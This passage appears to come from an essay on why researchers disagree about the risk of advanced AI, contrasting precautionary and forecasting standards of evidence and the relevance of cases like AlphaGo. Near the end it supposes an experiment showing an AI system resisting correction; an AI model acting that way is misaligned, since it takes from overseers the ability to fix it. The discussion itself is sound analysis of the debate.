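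The engineer's standard is not necessarily better. Precautions have drawbacks, such as the delays to useful AI that Horvitz warned about. If nobody has to show that a disaster is likely, almost any imagined disaster could justify stopping almost any technology. But the forecaster's standard has a serious weakness if the first clear evidence of danger would come too late to act on.

Researchers also differ over which past cases are relevant. AlphaGo harmed nobody, but that is reassuring about AGI only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Some concerned researchers say that their colleagues rely too much on familiar systems, and that people think about extinction in the detached way they think about myths and novels. These explanations are less neutral, because they assume that the skeptics are making a mistake. Skeptics can likewise explain concern about AI risk as a mistake. Grace,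 who takes the risk seriously, has tentatively suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited.

A demand for more evidence can also be a form of herding. Two researchers might both say that it is too early to tell, one because she is waiting for an experiment that shows an AI system resisting correction, and the other because she is waiting for her colleagues to look worried. If the experiment succeeded and the rest of the field ignored it, the first should change her mind, but the second would not.
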